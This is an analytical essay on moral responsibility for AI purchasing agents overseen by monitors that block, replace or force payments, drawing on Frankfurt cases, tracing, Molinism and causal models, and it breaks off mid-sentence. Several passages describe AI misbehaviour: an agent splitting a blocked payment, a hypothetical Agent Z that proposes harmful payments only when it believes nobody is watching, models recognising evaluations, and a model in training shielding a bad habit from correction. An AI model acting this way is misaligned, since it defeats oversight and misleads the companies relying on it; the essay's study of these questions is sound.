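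With software, an investigator can often compare the two runs directly, so they have less need to infer fault from the loss. An agent's behaviour after a block is better evidence of its aims than its original proposal. For example, a purchasing agent that split a blocked payment into smaller sums would reveal much more than it did by proposing the payment.

David Enoch compares moral judgement to judging a basketball coach who must pick a player for the last shot of a tied game. People can assess whether the choice was rational given the odds, regardless of the result. Enoch adds that the quality of a choice predicts future conduct better than its result does. A company deciding whether to keep using the agent needs that kind of prediction. If two copies of the agent skip a check and only one loses anything, both are equally likely to skip the next check.

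Williams thought that even the rationality of a choice can depend on luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* retells his story of a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family in serious hardship to try to become a great artist. Williams held that success could justify this decision afterwards. This is somewhat plausible when nobody can assess the painter's talent beforehand, but skipping a routine check isn't that kind of gamble.

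Michael Moore defends moral luck by pointing out that people resent wrongdoers more when they succeed, and feel guiltier when they themselves cause harm. He thinks the best explanation is that those who cause harm are more blameworthy. He also argues that "luck" ordinarily means something freakish, such as a hurricane-force wind that deflects a bullet, and that morality should ignore only this kind of luck. This defence fits monitored agents poorly because, if the monitor catches nearly every bad payment, its failure is the freakish event. Even on Moore's view, then, the resulting loss might add nothing to the agent's blame.

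Tiffany offers a different defence, arguing that the blame a person deserves for an act depends on both how responsible the person is and how wrong the act is. Two people can then be equally responsible while one has committed the worse offence, even if only outside factors kept the other from doing the same harm. Luck could therefore affect how much blame people deserve without changing how responsible they are. But an opponent will deny that sending money to a fraudster is a worse offence than doing everything one can to send it and failing.

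### The decision and the loss

Michael Zimmerman holds that luck can affect what people are responsible for, but not how responsible they are. Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, illustrates the distinction with two assassins. Marry shoots Fred dead. Harry fires at Fred with the same intention, but a bird stops the bullet. On Zimmerman's view, they are equally blameworthy, though only Marry is responsible for a death.

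Andrew Khoury goes further in *The objects of moral responsibility*, arguing that people are responsible only for their inner willings, the mental part of acting. He imagines Larry, a brain in a vat in a perfectly simulated world, who believes he is shooting Fred. Larry has no finger to move, so if he and Marry are responsible for the same things, she isn't responsible even for moving her finger. An AI agent tested against a simulated bank is in a similar position to Larry. If it can't tell that the bank is simulated, it can make the same bad choice there as with real money.

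Rolffs objects that Khoury's view would make most ordinary judgements about responsibility false, because nobody would ever be responsible for an outcome or even for an action. He also thinks Zimmerman can't explain how one person can be more responsible than another for the same outcome. His own solution is to distinguish people's internal responsibility for their willings from their external responsibility for their actions and outcomes. Luck in the results affects only external responsibility.

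On this view, the two copies of the purchasing agent have the same internal responsibility, but only one has external responsibility for a loss. That seems the best way to describe blocking. The blocked agent deserves whatever blame its decision deserves, but it has no loss to answer for. *Blameworthiness, willings, and practical decisions* defends a similar claim, that someone can be blameworthy for a practical decision itself. An AI agent's decision is easier to identify than a person's, since the monitor usually has a record of what the agent proposed.

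A blocked agent is like a man who tries to leave a room and finds the door locked. The lock keeps him in the room but doesn't change what he decided. Locke's man, by contrast, gladly stays in a room he couldn't have left. If both had promised to sit with a sick friend that evening, neither could have got there, but only Locke's man decided to break his promise. If the man who tried to leave had instead been setting out to rob a neighbour, he would be at fault for setting out, even though no robbery took place.

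A monitor can also intervene before the agent decides anything, for example by quarantining the forged invoice so that the agent never sees it. *Moral Luck Defended* (Hanna 2012) discusses Zimmerman's comparison of two more assassins. George shoots his target, but Georg can't take the shot because a truck blocks his view. Zimmerman considers them equally culpable, since Georg would freely have killed if he could. Hanna replies that people who have bad traits but don't act on them usually seem less culpable than people who do. Georg had at least planned a killing, but an agent that never saw the invoice had no plan to pay it. One could blame the agent only for what it would have chosen, which is harder to defend than blaming it for a payment it actually proposed.

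### When the monitor substitutes its own payment

Unlike blocking, replacement results in an action, but someone other than the agent chose it. Suppose the agent carelessly proposes paying the new account, and an honest monitor substitutes the old account number, so the supplier gets its $4,800. The agent is still answerable for its careless decision, and the controller gets the credit for paying the right party.

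However, the monitor changed only the account number, while the agent chose the amount and the date. If the agent had proposed $5,300 by mistake and the monitor had left that figure unchanged, the overpayment would still have been the agent's error, though the controller might share the blame for missing it. An executed action can therefore be partly the agent's and partly the controller's.

Now suppose the agent checks with the supplier, discovers the forgery and proposes paying the old account, but a dishonest manager's monitor changes the payment to the new account. The agent made a good decision and deserves credit, if software can deserve any. The manager is responsible for the theft, much like someone who commits a crime through an unwitting helper. People who judged the agents in these two examples only by where the money went would blame this one and praise the earlier, careless one.

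The careful agent helped cause the theft in one sense, because without its proposal the monitor would have had no payment to divert. But the agent didn't send the money to the fraudster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a woman who steps on your toes because someone pushed her. Her foot caused the pain, but you would stop blaming her once you learned about the push.

The agent also didn't know what the monitor would do. Someone who takes another person's lunch, reasonably believing it to be his own, has a similar excuse. The agent would lose this excuse if it had seen in last month's bank statement that the monitor had already diverted a payment. Proposing another payment through the same monitor would then be careless, even if the account number was right.

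### When the decision comes from outside

When the manager has forced the agent's decision, the agent's proposal matches the payment, but the agent hasn't made the decision in its own way. The agent is like the man in another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, who breaks into a house under hypnosis. Unlike the woman who was pushed, whose own intentions had nothing to do with your toes, he intended to break in, but someone else produced that intention.

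We can still praise or blame an agent for what it proposed if its action was replaced, but if the action was forced, the proposal is mainly evidence of what the controller wanted.

Philosophers who disagree about an unused override mostly agree that forcing excuses the agent, though for different reasons. Defenders of the Principle of Alternative Possibilities can say that the agent had no alternative. Frankfurt excused people who act only because they could not have done otherwise, as Jones would have if Black had taken control of his brain. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the decision didn't come from the agent's own mechanism. Others hold that people are responsible only for acts they are the source of, and here the source is the manager.

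Frankfurt's 1971 account is less clear about forcing. It ties responsibility to whether people identify with the motives that move them, so an addict who is glad of his addiction can be responsible for taking the drug. But a manager who can give an agent a new aim can presumably make it approve of that aim too, and it would be strange if this extra tampering made the agent responsible. So an agent saying that it stands by a payment is weak evidence that the decision was its own.

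An agent may also be at fault for letting someone gain control of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tom, who becomes violent when drunk and can't stop himself from punching someone. People still blame him because he chose to drink. Similarly, if an agent ignores a rule against installing unapproved software, and the software then rewrites its decision process, the agent's responsibility for the later payment might trace back to the installation. But Tom is to blame only if he had some idea of what drinking would lead to, and the agent would also need some reason to expect the danger.

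### Pressure, false inputs and edited instructions

Interference is often weaker than hypnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that threats, mental disorders and hypnotic suggestions range from mild to overwhelming, and that any line between those that leave a person alternatives and those that don't would be arbitrary. Even in a single case, it can be unclear whether the person had an alternative. When a man named Keyne hands his wallet to a mugger who threatens to kill him, he could have refused in the sense that he controlled his arm and knew how to refuse, but in another sense he couldn't, because he was rational and valued his life far more than his money.

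Pressure on an AI agent raises the same difficulty. The researcher who persuaded Ash to wipe its own mail set-up kept pressing until it offered a drastic solution, without altering the model. Suppose repeated messages marked "urgent" raise the probability that the purchasing agent proposes the new account from 0.1 to 0.6. The pressure makes a difference, but the agent still resists in four runs out of ten. We can't read shares of blame directly from these numbers, because they measure how often the agent gives in, not how well it could recognise reasons to resist.

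False inputs are different because they can leave the decision process intact. If the manager plants a convincing email in which the supplier appears to confirm its new account, the agent may reason well and still pay the fraudster. How far its ignorance excuses it depends on whether it should have checked the email. If it accepts an obvious forgery, it shares the fault with the manager, but if it phones the number on file and an accomplice confirms the change, it has probably done enough.

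Edited instructions are the hardest of these to classify. Suppose the manager adds a line telling the agent to always pay the account on the newest invoice. The line could be an order that the agent considers and follows, as an employee would. But a language model's instructions also help determine how it weighs everything else it reads, so the line could instead count as part of the decision process, in which case adding it begins to look like forcing.

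An investigator can apply Fischer and Ravizza's test for responsiveness by leaving the new line in place and adding increasingly strong evidence of fraud. If the agent eventually objects, the line gave it a reason to pay without taking over its decision, and the agent keeps some responsibility. If it pays the new account regardless of the evidence, the manager has come close to forcing the payment. The test doesn't give an exact boundary, but it is more informative than asking whether the manager changed the model or only its instructions.

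### A warning that would never have arrived

An agent can also do wrong by failing to act. Suppose the agent notices that an invoice is forged while a clerk is preparing to pay it. It ought to warn the directors but doesn't bother, and the clerk pays. The agent doesn't know that the dishonest manager's monitor would have blocked any warning.

A similar example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy involves Bob, who sees a robbery outside his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. He doesn't know that every phone in the city is out of order. Bob seems responsible for not trying to call, but not for failing to call. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* reaches a similar verdict about John, who doesn't try to save a drowning child and would have been stopped by unseen sharks if he had. By the same reasoning, the agent is responsible for not trying to warn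 the directors, but not for the fact that they weren't warned.

The difficulty is that the monitor never did anything, and neither did Black, whose presence Frankfurt thought irrelevant to Jones's responsibility. Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, uses this to challenge Frankfurt with a series of four cases:

- Sharks: sharks already in the water would have stopped John from reaching the child. A mail filter that deletes every warning would be similar.
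- Penned-in Sharks: an observer would have released the sharks if John had jumped in. This resembles a monitor that reads each message and blocks warnings.
- Sloth: there are no sharks, but if John had seriously considered a rescue, the observer would have given him an irresistible urge not to attempt one. A program standing ready to alter the agent's decision would do the same.
- Hero: John saves the child on his own. If he had seriously considered not doing so, the observer would have given him an irresistible urge to save her.

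Swenson argues that there is no relevant difference between each case and the next. If John isn't responsible for failing to save the child in Sharks, he isn't responsible for saving her in Hero. Hero has the same structure as Frankfurt's story, so Jones wouldn't be responsible for his vote either, and an override that never intervened would still excuse the agent.

Fischer and Ravizza tried to separate Sharks from Penned-in Sharks. They judge John by imagining that he jumps in and that no other event starts a new chain of causes leading to the drowning. In Penned-in Sharks, this means the observer doesn't release the sharks, so John could have saved the child. Swenson objects that sharks noticing a swimmer would also start such a chain. Fischer and Ravizza reply that John's jump would lead the sharks to notice him, but it would equally lead the observer to act.

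Jeremy Byrd's solution is to rule out only the choices of rational agents. In the warning case, the agent would then be responsible for the directors' ignorance if a human reviewer would have chosen to block the message, but not if an automatic filter would have deleted it. It is hard to see why the agent's responsibility should depend on whether a person or a filter would have stopped the message.

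Randolph Clarke separates Penned-in Sharks from Sloth by proposing that people are responsible for not doing something only if they could have done it had they intended to. As expected, this means the agent isn't responsible for failing to send the blocked warning, since it would have failed even if it had intended to send one. But Swenson points out that Clarke has no matching requirement for actions. Suppose Black would stop Jones from voting for candidate B, but only after Jones formed an intention to do so, and Jones votes for A on his own. On Clarke's view, Jones could be responsible for voting for A but not for refraining from voting for B, even though he knew he was doing both.

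A deeper explanation may come from Carolina Sartorio, who argues that an action, unlike an omission, can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. If she is right, the monitor makes a difference without doing anything, because its presence prevents the agent's silence from being a cause of the loss. Swenson answers with a version of Sloth in which the observer would have killed John with lightning as soon as he considered a rescue. Sartorio's principle seems to excuse John in this version but not in the original, though the two cases look alike.

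Cova (2017) replies, in keeping with his earlier point about Jillian, that Swenson overlooks two basic conditions for responsibility, which Cova calls performance and explanation. Because of the sharks, all John failed to do was attempt a rescue, while Jones did vote. That difference seems enough reason to resist Swenson's conclusion, even if nobody has found a principle that handles every case. Swenson admits that one could reverse his argument and hold John responsible in Sharks. He prefers not to, partly because he finds the verdict on Sharks more intuitive and the case more realistic.

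Whichever side is right, the unused block doesn't improve the agent's decision to stay silent. If the agent had known about the block, it would have a better excuse, since it would have had no reason to send a message that could never arrive. But it might then be at fault for not trying something else, such as alerting the clerk.

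## What the agent would have chosen: settled choice-profiles

An agent's choice-profile is a complete list of what it would propose in every situation it could face, including situations that never arise. For example, a purchasing agent might propose paying the genuine account when a forged invoice arrives in the morning, but the fraudster's account when one arrives marked "urgent" minutes before a deadline. The profile can be written as a function c from situations to choices, where c(s) is what the agent would propose in situation s. If the agent chooses partly at random, c(s) gives a probability for each possible proposal. A profile is settled if it is already fixed when the occasion arises. A settled profile can still involve chance, as when an agent has had the same 0.1 probability of proposing the fraudster's account since the day of its release.

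"Choice-profile" is not a standard term, but reinforcement learning researchers call much the same thing a policy, like the π in Langlois and Everitt's work. Game theorists call a player's full plan a strategy, and philosophers speak of dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. Unlike fragility, a strategy is something the player picks, so whether anyone can blame an agent for its profile depends partly on which of the two it more closely resembles.

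With a monitor, the executed action is m(s, c(s)), where c(s) is the action the agent proposes in situation s and m is the monitor's rule for turning the situation and the proposal into an action. Blocking and replacement are part of m, and forcing changes c. A controller can also leave m and c unchanged and choose the situation s.

### Three agents with the same bank record

Suppose three companies each give a purchasing agent the same 1,000 tasks, and none of the companies ends up making a harmful payment. Agent X proposes no harmful payments. Agent Y proposes 40, and its monitor blocks them all. Agent Z proposes none while it believes someone is watching, but would propose 40 if it believed nobody was.

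| Agent | Harmful payments executed | Harmful payments proposed while watched | Harmful payments it would propose unwatched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The bank can identify Y from the log of proposals, but its records can't distinguish X from Z, whose logs are identical. X and Z differ only in what they would have done in situations that never arose.

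The main argument for judging an agent by its profile is that a monitor can make the records of an honest agent and a crooked one identical. If the monitor always pays the account on file, whatever the agent proposes, then m gives the same result for every proposal, and the executed payments carry no information about c. The two agents then differ only in their profiles. Their proposals reveal part of that difference, but only for the situations that come up, and in Z's case only for situations in which it feels watched.

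The difference matters in practice because monitors fail and companies move agents to new jobs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the aim as understanding how far people can trust a model to behave as intended in every situation it might encounter, and adds that nobody can test this exhaustively. In effect, OpenAI wants to know the model's choice-profile.

To tell X from Z, a tester has to give them tasks during which they believe nobody is watching. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this consistency, which X has and Z lacks, in its constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes. But disguising a test is hard. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder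 to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-deployment test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated.

Z's chance of passing as X depends heavily on how often it sees through the tester's disguises. Suppose the tester gives Z 1,000 disguised tasks, and Z makes a harmful proposal on 4% of the tasks it believes are unwatched. If Z sees through none of the disguises, the tester should expect about 40 harmful proposals and is almost certain to see at least one. If Z sees through 90% of the disguises, the tester should expect four, and the chance of seeing none is about 2%. If Z sees through 99%, that chance rises to about 67%, so Z would probably pass as X.

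But a model that behaves differently in tests may behave better in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which it called somewhat surprising. A tester who assumed these models resembled Z would misjudge them.

### Blame for payments nobody proposed

Over the 1,000 tasks, X and Z did exactly the same things. Blaming Z for 40 harmful proposals means blaming it for something it never did, and a disposition to do wrong isn't itself a wrong act. People don't normally owe an apology for a lie they would have told if the conversation had gone differently.

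Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, borrow the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person if that person is its author, so that others can ask what values lay behind it and judge the person's character accordingly. Holding someone accountable goes further, because it makes the conduct a basis for praise, blame or punishment. Braham and van Hees are concerned with accountability for outcomes, which they think requires that the person's conduct helped cause the outcome. Z's unwatched proposals don't exist, so they have caused nothing. Its profile may justify a low opinion of Z and a refusal to leave it alone with the company's money, but it can't make Z accountable for a loss.

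A profile also covers too much. Almost anyone would do something terrible under some combination of threats, exhaustion and lies, so a single bad entry can't be enough to condemn an agent. One could instead weight each situation by how often it occurs. If p(s) is the probability of situation s and h(s) is the probability that the agent would make a harmful proposal in it, the agent's overall risk is

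R = Σ p(s) · h(s).

For Y, R is 0.04 on these tasks. If Y makes harmful proposals only when it receives a forged invoice, R would be 0 at a company that forgers never target, even though Y itself would be no different. R is therefore a good guide to where a company can safely use the agent, but a poor measure of what the agent deserves.

A more modest use of the profile avoids both problems by treating its other entries as evidence about a decision the agent really made. Fischer and Ravizza's test for responsiveness to reasons already uses them in this way. On 960 of the tasks, Z would have made a harmless proposal even if it had thought no one was watching. On the other 40, it did so only because it thought someone was watching, so it deserves little credit for those. This criticism concerns proposals Z actually made, so it doesn't require anyone to blame Z for the payments it never proposed.

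### Strategies as things to answer for

Braham and van Hees give strategies a larger role. They model a situation as a game with players, the strategies open to each, a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies, and each player's preferences among the outcomes. A player is morally responsible for an outcome if the player's conduct resulted from a suitably autonomous choice, that conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and the player had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

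The idle override fits this form. The agent can check changed accounts or pay without checking. The dishonest manager can stand ready to divert the money or leave the monitor alone. The supplier gets paid only if the agent checks and the manager leaves the monitor alone. In the other three combinations, including the one that occurred, the fraudster gets $4,800.

Beckers objects to how such a model treats a bystander. In Beckers's version of the Frankfurt case, Jones poisons Smith, but Black had planned to manipulate Jones into shooting Smith if Jones didn't use poison. Under Braham and van Hees's rule, in effect, Smith dies if Jones poisons him or if Black adopts this plan. Each is enough on its own, so both men count as causes of the death, although Black only watched. Braham and van Hees say that their theory assigns responsibility correctly in Frankfurt's example. According to Beckers,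 they admit that it can't handle a conditional strategy like Black's, but think this doesn't matter when the question is about Jones. That defence is weak, and it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know about the manager as well as the agent.

Beckers also has a more basic objection. Most philosophers hold that causes are events, omissions or properties of events. "If the agent picks the old account, divert the money" is none of these, so it is unclear how it could cause anything.

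Braham and van Hees have a partial answer, because they describe the causes in their theory as events that consist of *enacting* a strategy. The manager's installation of the diverting rule is such an event, and it can have effects. But this doesn't correct the verdict on the idle override, because the rule was never triggered, so installing it didn't send the money anywhere.

The answer helps even less with the agent. The manager adopted a plan at a particular time, but an agent with a trained profile has usually never adopted that profile. Other people produced it by training the agent. Strategies therefore seem to describe what managers and designers answer for better than what agents do.

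*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines the blameworthiness of an action by comparing it with the other actions the agent could have taken. A footnote adds that a strategy could determine a whole sequence of actions without changing the framework. This is a more natural role for a profile, which explains the agent's actions, while the agent is responsible for the actions themselves.

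Whoever sets up a game decides who can be found responsible by choosing the players. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with a problem from Helen Beebee. Someone promises to water a friend's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. The Queen of England didn't water it either, so a theory that counts that person's failure to water the plant as a cause may have to count hers too. Braham and van Hees avoid this by leaving the Queen out of the game. Leaving her out is harmless, but if the only players are the agent and the manager, the analysis can't find the designer responsible.

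### "I can do no other"

An agent may still be answerable for its choice even if its profile was settled long before the forged invoice arrived, seemingly leaving it nothing to decide. Luther's "I can do no other" supports this, because he wasn't offering an excuse. Daniel Dennett, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among PAP's opponents, argued in 1984 that Luther was taking full responsibility for his stand.

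Frankfurt called Luther's condition volitional necessity. Because of what he cares about, a person in this condition can't bring himself to act differently, and he doesn't want to be able to. An addict who hates his addiction can't act differently either, but that is because his craving overpowers what he cares about. On this view, a settled choice can be fully a person's own. It is hard to say whether agent X is more like Luther or the addict, because nobody knows whether a purchasing agent cares about anything.

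Robert Kane, who thinks that responsibility is incompatible with determinism, agrees that Luther could be responsible but gives a different reason. Kane calls an action *will-settled* if the person's motives decisively favour it beforehand, and *will-setting* if the person resolves a conflict between motives by acting. In his best-known example of will-setting, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants both to help and to get to her meeting, and nothing settles which she will do until she chooses. Luther's refusal to recant was will-settled, so Kane would hold him responsible for it only if earlier will-setting choices had helped to make him a man who couldn't recant.

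The businesswoman's choice settles what she most wants. If an agent has a 0.1 probability of proposing the new account, its profile also leaves the result open, but its proposal settles nothing of that kind. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay the same while it is in use. So after proposing the new account once, the agent will still have a 0.1 probability of proposing it for the next such invoice, unless something else has changed.

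Theologians have a similar problem with the saints in heaven, who can't sin and yet are supposed to be free. Tamburro (2014), in *The Free Actions of Glorified Saints*, asks how someone can believe both that God can't prevent sin without destroying free will and that he does so in heaven. One common answer, which resembles Kane's account of Luther, is that the saints helped to form their own characters through the choices they made on earth. An AI agent that behaves perfectly from its first day has made no such earlier choices, so if Kane is right, it deserves no credit for its good conduct.

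### Tracing a choice to an earlier one

Philosophers call this way of explaining responsibility "tracing." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls a person's responsibility for an act derivative if they failed some condition for responsibility at the time but met it at a suitable earlier time. Tom, who chose to drink and then couldn't stop himself from punching someone, is a typical case. Fischer and Tognazzini's *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) says that tracing requires both control over the earlier choice and a reasonable chance of knowing its likely results.

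In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that many cases less simple than Tom's fail the knowledge requirement. One of his examples is Jeff, a rude and unfeeling middle manager. When his superiors tell him to lay off long-serving employees, he does it cruelly and without reflection. Jeff made himself this way at fifteen. He had noticed that boys who behaved like jerks seemed to attract girls, so after some hesitation he practised being one, and within a school year he no longer had to pretend.

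Jeff seems responsible for how he treated the employees. But if his character left him no control over it, his responsibility must trace back to the decision he made at fifteen, and no boy of fifteen could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that philosophers must abandon tracing, revise the knowledge requirement, or accept that people are responsible less often than commonly thought.

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff lacked control. People blame jerks because they assume that a jerk can rise above his habits. Even if Jeff couldn't, they argue, he didn't need to be able to foresee the layoffs, only that the character he was acquiring would lead him to treat *some* people badly at *some* time. Vargas had anticipated this reply and suggested changing the story so that Jeff thinks he is only becoming cool. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he should still have expected his new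 manner to hurt people. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, likewise argues that tracing is much less problematic than Vargas thinks when the knowledge requirement is examined more closely.

Fischer and Tognazzini are probably right about Jeff. But as Shabo (2014) points out in *More Trouble with Tracing*, their strategy depends on finding the right description of what the person later did. If the description is broad enough, almost anything is foreseeable. The designer of any agent can foresee that it will sometimes do something harmful, and tracing on that basis would make designers responsible for everything their agents did. A narrower description, such as "it will skip checks when a deadline is close", is more useful because it distinguishes a designer who had seen signs of this habit from one who had looked carefully and found none.

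Agule (2016) would give up tracing altogether because of people he calls unlucky Odysseus agents. Odysseus knew that the Sirens' song would take away his self-control, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. If someone takes sensible precautions like this and they fail, it seems wrong to hold him responsible for what he does next. This isn't a strong reason to reject tracing, since its defenders can say that no blame carries forward from a careful earlier choice. But they do have to say this to answer Agule, and a company that tested its agent thoroughly and monitored it closely could then point to its precautions if the agent caused a loss anyway.

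### What training leaves to trace

Some of an AI agent's later choices do trace back to its earlier ones. Many agents keep notes that they read at the start of later tasks. Suppose that after a month of uneventful phone calls, the purchasing agent writes that checking this supplier's account details is a waste of time. The next month it reads the note, skips the call and pays the fraudster. When it wrote the note, it could not have foreseen this forgery, but it could have foreseen that it would skip checks it was supposed to make. If the agent can be responsible for anything, it is responsible for the payment in much the same way as Jeff is for his cruelty.

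Most of an agent's profile comes from training, though, and there the comparison with Jeff is weaker. A model in training does make choices, and the rewards it gets for them shape its later choices, as popularity shaped Jeff's. But Jeff decided to change himself and chose what to practise, whereas a model's designer chooses its tasks and rewards, and a half-trained model usually cannot predict how these will change it. A model would be an exception if it realised it was in training and chose its answers to protect a bad habit from correction. Otherwise, tracing responsibility back leads to the people who trained the agent rather than to the agent itself.

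Whether this excuses the agent is disputed, and tracing can't settle the dispute. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, an agent that meets their conditions of responsiveness and ownership can answer for its choices even though someone else formed its profile. If Kane is right, an agent that has never set its own will isn't ultimately responsible for anything. Braham and van Hees mention a human case that divides people in a similar way, that of Robert Harris, a murderer whose sadism seemed to stem from childhood abuse. They suggest that one can condemn such a person for what he does but not hold him accountable, because he never had the option of choosing differently.

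### Choosing the situation to get the choice

A controller who knows an agent's profile may not need to block, replace or force anything. Suppose the dishonest manager tries out different invoices on copies of the agent. The copies check changed accounts carefully, except when an invoice is marked "urgent" and arrives within ten minutes of the day's payment deadline. The manager then arranges for the forged invoice to meet both conditions. The deadline is real, nobody has altered the agent's decision process, and the monitor does not intervene. The agent skips the check and proposes paying the new account.

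Even a very careful agent can be steered this way. Suppose it would pay the fraudster in only one in a thousand versions of the task. A manager who tries 5,000 randomly chosen versions on copies of the agent has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in which it pays.

Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, thought God governs the world in a similar way. On his view, God knew before creating anyone what every possible person would freely choose in every possible situation. God could therefore carry out a plan through people's free choices by deciding whom to create and what situations to put them in. A standard example is the apostle Peter, who denied three times that he knew Jesus. God knew Peter would freely do this if people challenged him in the high priest's courtyard, and let the situation arise. Molinists still hold Peter responsible, because God didn't cause his choice.

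Critics of Molinism ask what could make it true that Peter would deny Jesus if Peter didn't yet exist and nothing determined his choice. The manager avoids this problem because they can run an exact copy of the agent. That works only because the agent is deterministic once its random numbers are fixed, whereas Molinists think people's free choices are not determined.

Other critics say that a God who chooses people's circumstances, knowing exactly what will result, controls them as thoroughly as a puppeteer would. Molinists reply that God decides whether Peter is ever in the courtyard, but not what Peter would do there. If there were no situation in which Peter would freely stand firm, God couldn't get him to do so freely. Similarly, the manager can't find an invoice that works if the agent would never pay a fraudster. Steering therefore succeeds only by exploiting a weakness that the agent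 really has. The harder the manager had to look for that weakness, the less it counts against the agent. An agent that gives way to the first urgent invoice seems careless, but a very careful agent might still give way to one version in thousands.

The Molinists' reply isn't available to someone who both trains an agent and chooses its situations, because the reply relies on a God who doesn't control what Peter would do in the courtyard. A dishonest designer could train the agent to rush urgent invoices and then send it one, which amounts to forcing the payment in two stages.

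Tamburro discusses how to divide blame between someone who acts and someone who foresees the act. In one example, Tom, a psychiatric nurse, knows that his patient Harry tends to grab people in fits of rage but does nothing, and Harry stabs Dick. Tamburro calls Harry *agentially* responsible because his action caused the stabbing, while Tom may be *morally* responsible for failing to prevent it. If Harry has the mental capacities that moral responsibility requires, he is responsible in both ways and bears more of the blame. Tamburro uses this comparison to explain how defenders of free will shift the blame for evil from God to his creatures.

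An honest manager who had noticed the agent's habit but still let it handle urgent invoices alone would be in Tom's position. The dishonest manager wanted the payment, searched for the conditions that would produce it and set them up, so he is to blame for the theft and can't claim the smaller share of blame that goes to a bystander. The agent could not have known that anyone had arranged the timing, so it is at most to blame for skipping a check under pressure.

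## Calculating each party's share with causal models

We can know that the manager bears more of the blame than the agent without knowing how much more, or whether the agent bears any. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to calculate each party's share. They write a case as a set of equations, use them to decide who caused the harm, and measure how much difference each party expected its own choice to make. People can still disagree about the answer, but they can usually trace the disagreement to a particular number or definition.

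### Two cases as equations

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Let A be 1 if the purchasing agent proposes paying the fraudster's account and 0 if it declines. Let F be 1 if the dishonest manager's override fires and sends the money there itself. Let H be 1 if the harm happens, meaning that the fraudster gets the $4,800. Two equations describe the idle override:

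H = A or F

F = not A

The harm happens if the agent proposes the payment or the override fires, and the override fires exactly when the agent declines.

These equations run in only one direction. Changing what the agent proposes changes whether the override fires, but disabling the override doesn't change what the agent proposed. To work out what would have happened otherwise, we give a variable a new value, ignore the equation that normally determines it, and recalculate the rest. In the actual case, A is 1, so F is 0 and H is 1. If we change A to 0, F becomes 1 and H is still 1.

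An honest monitor that sometimes misses a bad payment needs only one equation, in which B is 1 if the monitor blocks the payment:

H = A and not B

### Did the agent's payment cause the loss?

Under a common legal test, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the act. By this test, neither the agent's payment nor the override caused the theft. The payment didn't because the override would have sent the money anyway, and the override didn't because it never fired.

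Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, discusses a case with the same equations. A trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee obviously caused the death. To explain why, Beckers starts from a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright, on which a cause is a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set (NESS). One event directly causes another, on this test, if three things hold:

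- Both events happened.
- The cause, together with some other actual facts (or on its own), guarantees the effect, whatever else varies.
- Those other facts don't guarantee the effect without the cause.

The agent's proposal passes the test because it guarantees the loss whether or not the override fires, and nothing guarantees the loss if we leave both the proposal and the override open.

NESS also counts something as a cause if it leads to the effect through a chain of direct causes. Suppose the agent honestly declines to pay the new account. Its refusal directly causes the override to fire, which directly causes the loss, so NESS counts the refusal as a cause of the theft. Beckers calls this kind of result absurd and uses a stricter test, counterfactual NESS (CNESS). Under CNESS, an action is a cause only if it leads to the effect along some path of direct causes and the agent had an alternative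 that would not have led to the effect along the same path or a shorter path made up of the same variables.

When the agent proposes the payment, the path runs from A to H. If it had declined, the only path to the loss would have run through F, which isn't on the actual path, so the proposal is a cause. When the agent declines, the path runs from A through F to H. If it had proposed the payment instead, the path would have run from A to H, and both of those variables are already on the actual path, so the refusal isn't a cause. An agent that proposes the payment therefore causes the loss even though it couldn't have prevented it, which is the condition that Rowe's verdict on the train and the dog required.

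CNESS doesn't clear every honest agent whose payment a monitor diverts, because its result depends on which alternative actions the causal model includes. If the agent could have prevented the theft by proposing nothing, since the override would then have had no payment to divert, its honest proposal is a cause of the theft. The agent's excuse must then be that it didn't know about the override.

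Halpern and Judea Pearl's rival definition of causation, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, gives the same result for the idle override, but for a different reason. If we hold fixed that the override didn't fire and suppose the agent had declined, the loss would not have occurred, so the proposal was a cause.

The definitions disagree about some other cases. Beckers imagines a man who loads a gun that another man never fires. In a similar case, the purchasing agent drafts a payment to the fraudster, which a clerk has to release. The override pays the fraudster from another account if and only if the clerk doesn't release the draft. The clerk doesn't release it, so the override pays. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, the draft is part of a cause, because changing both the draft and the clerk's decision would have prevented the loss, while changing either alone would not. On CNESS it isn't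 a cause, which seems right because nobody used the draft.

### How much difference the agent expected to make

An agent can cause a loss that it had no reason to expect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure blameworthiness by what the agent believed before it acted. They take each alternative in turn and ask how much more likely the harm was, given what the agent did, than it would have been under that alternative. They call the difference δ (and count it as zero if it is negative). They then reduce it if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

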